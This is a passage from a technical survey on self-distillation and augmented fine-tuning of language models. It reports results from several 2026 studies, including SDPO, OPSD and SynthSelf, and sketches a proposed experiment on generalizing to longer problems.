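Giving the teacher the answer can also harm the student. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model math problems with and without a full solution in the prompt. With the solution, the model's accuracy rose from 30% to 98%. Its average response also shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and the number of words such as "wait" and "perhaps" fell from 183 to 9.

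They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of these short, correct responses, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses that the model had written without help left it at 51.0%. The model had learned from the short responses to write with a confidence that depended on having the solution. When Kim and colleagues penalized words of doubt during reinforcement learning, accuracy also fell, but by less. Even a version of self-distillation that trained the student on its own responses lowered accuracy on the competition by about 40%.

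Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, tested whether the gains carry over to new problems. They studied two methods closely related to Shenfeld and colleagues' method, but not that method itself. In one, called SDPO, the teacher gets a successful attempt by the same model, along with any error messages. They trained three models on half of a set of programming problems and tested them on the other half. SDPO produced large gains on the training problems but lowered accuracy on the new ones by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new ones by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

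The other method, OPSD, gives the teacher a reference solution to a mathematical problem. Replacing this solution with one to a different problem, or leaving it out, generally didn't hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Most of the improvement from OPSD came from using a teacher that reasoned at length to train a student that normally didn't. An improvement after self-distillation therefore doesn't prove that the student has learned anything from the teacher's context.

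A coin teacher would avoid part of this trouble. Its worked examples show how to solve such problems but don't contain the answer to the current one, so the student wouldn't learn unfounded confidence. Distillation may still have side effects. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that a distilled student can fail questions when the original context is put back into the prompt, even though it answers them correctly without that context.

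### Writing out what follows from the data

Lampinen and Chaudhry, whose comparison of prompting and fine-tuning is in the previous section, also used the model's in-context abilities to improve the training data. In augmented fine-tuning, the model reads the training documents and writes down what follows from them. The developer then adds these inferences to the data and fine-tunes as usual.

They used two kinds of prompt. In the local prompt, they gave the model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and reversals. For instance, the model should infer from "trillips are taller than zax" that zax are shorter than trillips. In the global prompt, they gave it the whole dataset and asked what it could infer from one document using the others.

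With the added inferences, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and better on nonsense comparisons and simple logical deductions. It also did better on many of the questions about disguised animals and objects, though categories with only one known fact remained hard.

A model trained on its own prompted answers can outdo them, because the prompted model has to find the relevant facts in a long text and draw the conclusion while it answers. With augmentation, the model draws the conclusion beforehand and then trains on it. The smaller version of Gemini also gained, although it was worse at using its prompt.

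Augmented fine-tuning also worked better when the researchers split the same text into sentences and made each one a separate training example. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model may learn little from the second.

The evidence is much weaker for procedures. A program wrote the notes that helped with derivatoids. Notes from a language model didn't help, though Lampinen and Chaudhry hadn't refined the prompt for them.

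### Small models need a better teacher

In October 2026, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, tested self-distillation on Qwen2.5 models that may be too small to learn much from a prompt. They also proposed an alternative, SynthSelf, in which a larger model of the same family rewrites each demonstration in its own words. A program discards rewrites whose final answer differs from the original, and the small model then trains on the rest by ordinary fine-tuning. These are the results on chemistry questions, with a 7-billion-parameter model doing the rewriting:

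| Size of the trained model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | SynthSelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 56.8% | 38.5% | 63.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 64.9% | 53.6% | 67.1% |
| 3 billion | 68.8% | 65.9% | 69.6% |

The models' average score across the three sizes and four sets of tasks was 34.2% before training, 52.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.1% after self-distillation and 56.4% after SynthSelf. On medical questions, however, ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation both lowered the score, and SynthSelf raised it only from 42.3% to 45.9%. General abilities changed little with any of these methods.

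Koh and colleagues argue that self-distillation failed because the small models were poor teachers. When these models rewrote demonstrations of tool use, accuracy fell as low as 60%, and some rewrites left out the reasoning.

They attribute SynthSelf's success to the rewritten text being close to what the small model would write itself. They measured this closeness by the probability the small model assigned to the text. Rewrites by two stronger models from outside the Qwen2.5 family were less probable by this measure and, on average, gave slightly worse results. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 23 mathematical datasets. The more a dataset changed the model's behaviour, the more the model forgot, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

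*Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Students trained to copy a commercial model's brief solutions, averaging 247 tokens, ended with almost no accuracy. When the same solutions were instead given to the teacher as context, performance held steady or improved slightly.

SynthSelf supports the view that the usual training data is the problem, because its last stage is ordinary fine-tuning with only the text changed. But it needs a larger model of the same family, so the in-context ability it draws on isn't the student's own. The main experiments used only Qwen2.5 models, and none of the tests involved longer problems.

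### The missing test of length

Lee and colleagues extended a model's addition to 100 digits by training it on its own answers to gradually longer questions. It is still unclear whether a student trained only on short problems would also learn the prompted model's ability to solve longer ones.

The invented object with five states and three actions, described earlier, would suit an experiment. The researchers would fix one table of rules and choose a model that can follow it for 40 steps after reading a few four-step examples. This model would be the teacher and would always have those examples in its prompt. The students would practise on problems of one to five steps without examples, writing out every step. Each student could practise on all of these problems, since there are only 1,815, not counting those that differ only in the names used.

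One student model would be fine-tuned on correct solutions in the ordinary way. A second would write its own solutions and be trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers would then test both on problems of up to 40 steps, with no examples in the prompt, and record the per-step error rate at each length.

The second student might not do much better. On short problems, a good teacher gives nearly all of its probability to the correct next token, so training on its probabilities is almost the same as training on correct solutions. LaMDA trained on correct solutions to short coin problems did worse on long ones than the prompted model. The teacher's probabilities on five-step problems also contain little information about what it would do at step 30.

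Distillation might still work better than ordinary fine-tuning. If the teacher gives the right token a probability of 98%, distillation stops raising the student's probability once it reaches 98%, while ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising it towards 100%. The student's weights might therefore change less, which could preserve the general ability to continue a list that the prompted model relies on. If the second student kept a low error rate at 40 steps and the first didn't, short problems would have been enough, and the first student's failure would be due to the usual way of training on them.

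A third student could practise on problems of up to 20 steps, with the teacher still reading only four-step examples. The teacher would then supply information about long problems that isn't in the short solutions. People would have provided no correct solution longer than four steps, so the student would have the same kind of data as in Anil and colleagues' claim. If it solved problems of 20 steps or more without a prompt, fine-tuning would have taught it a skill that the short solutions alone had not.
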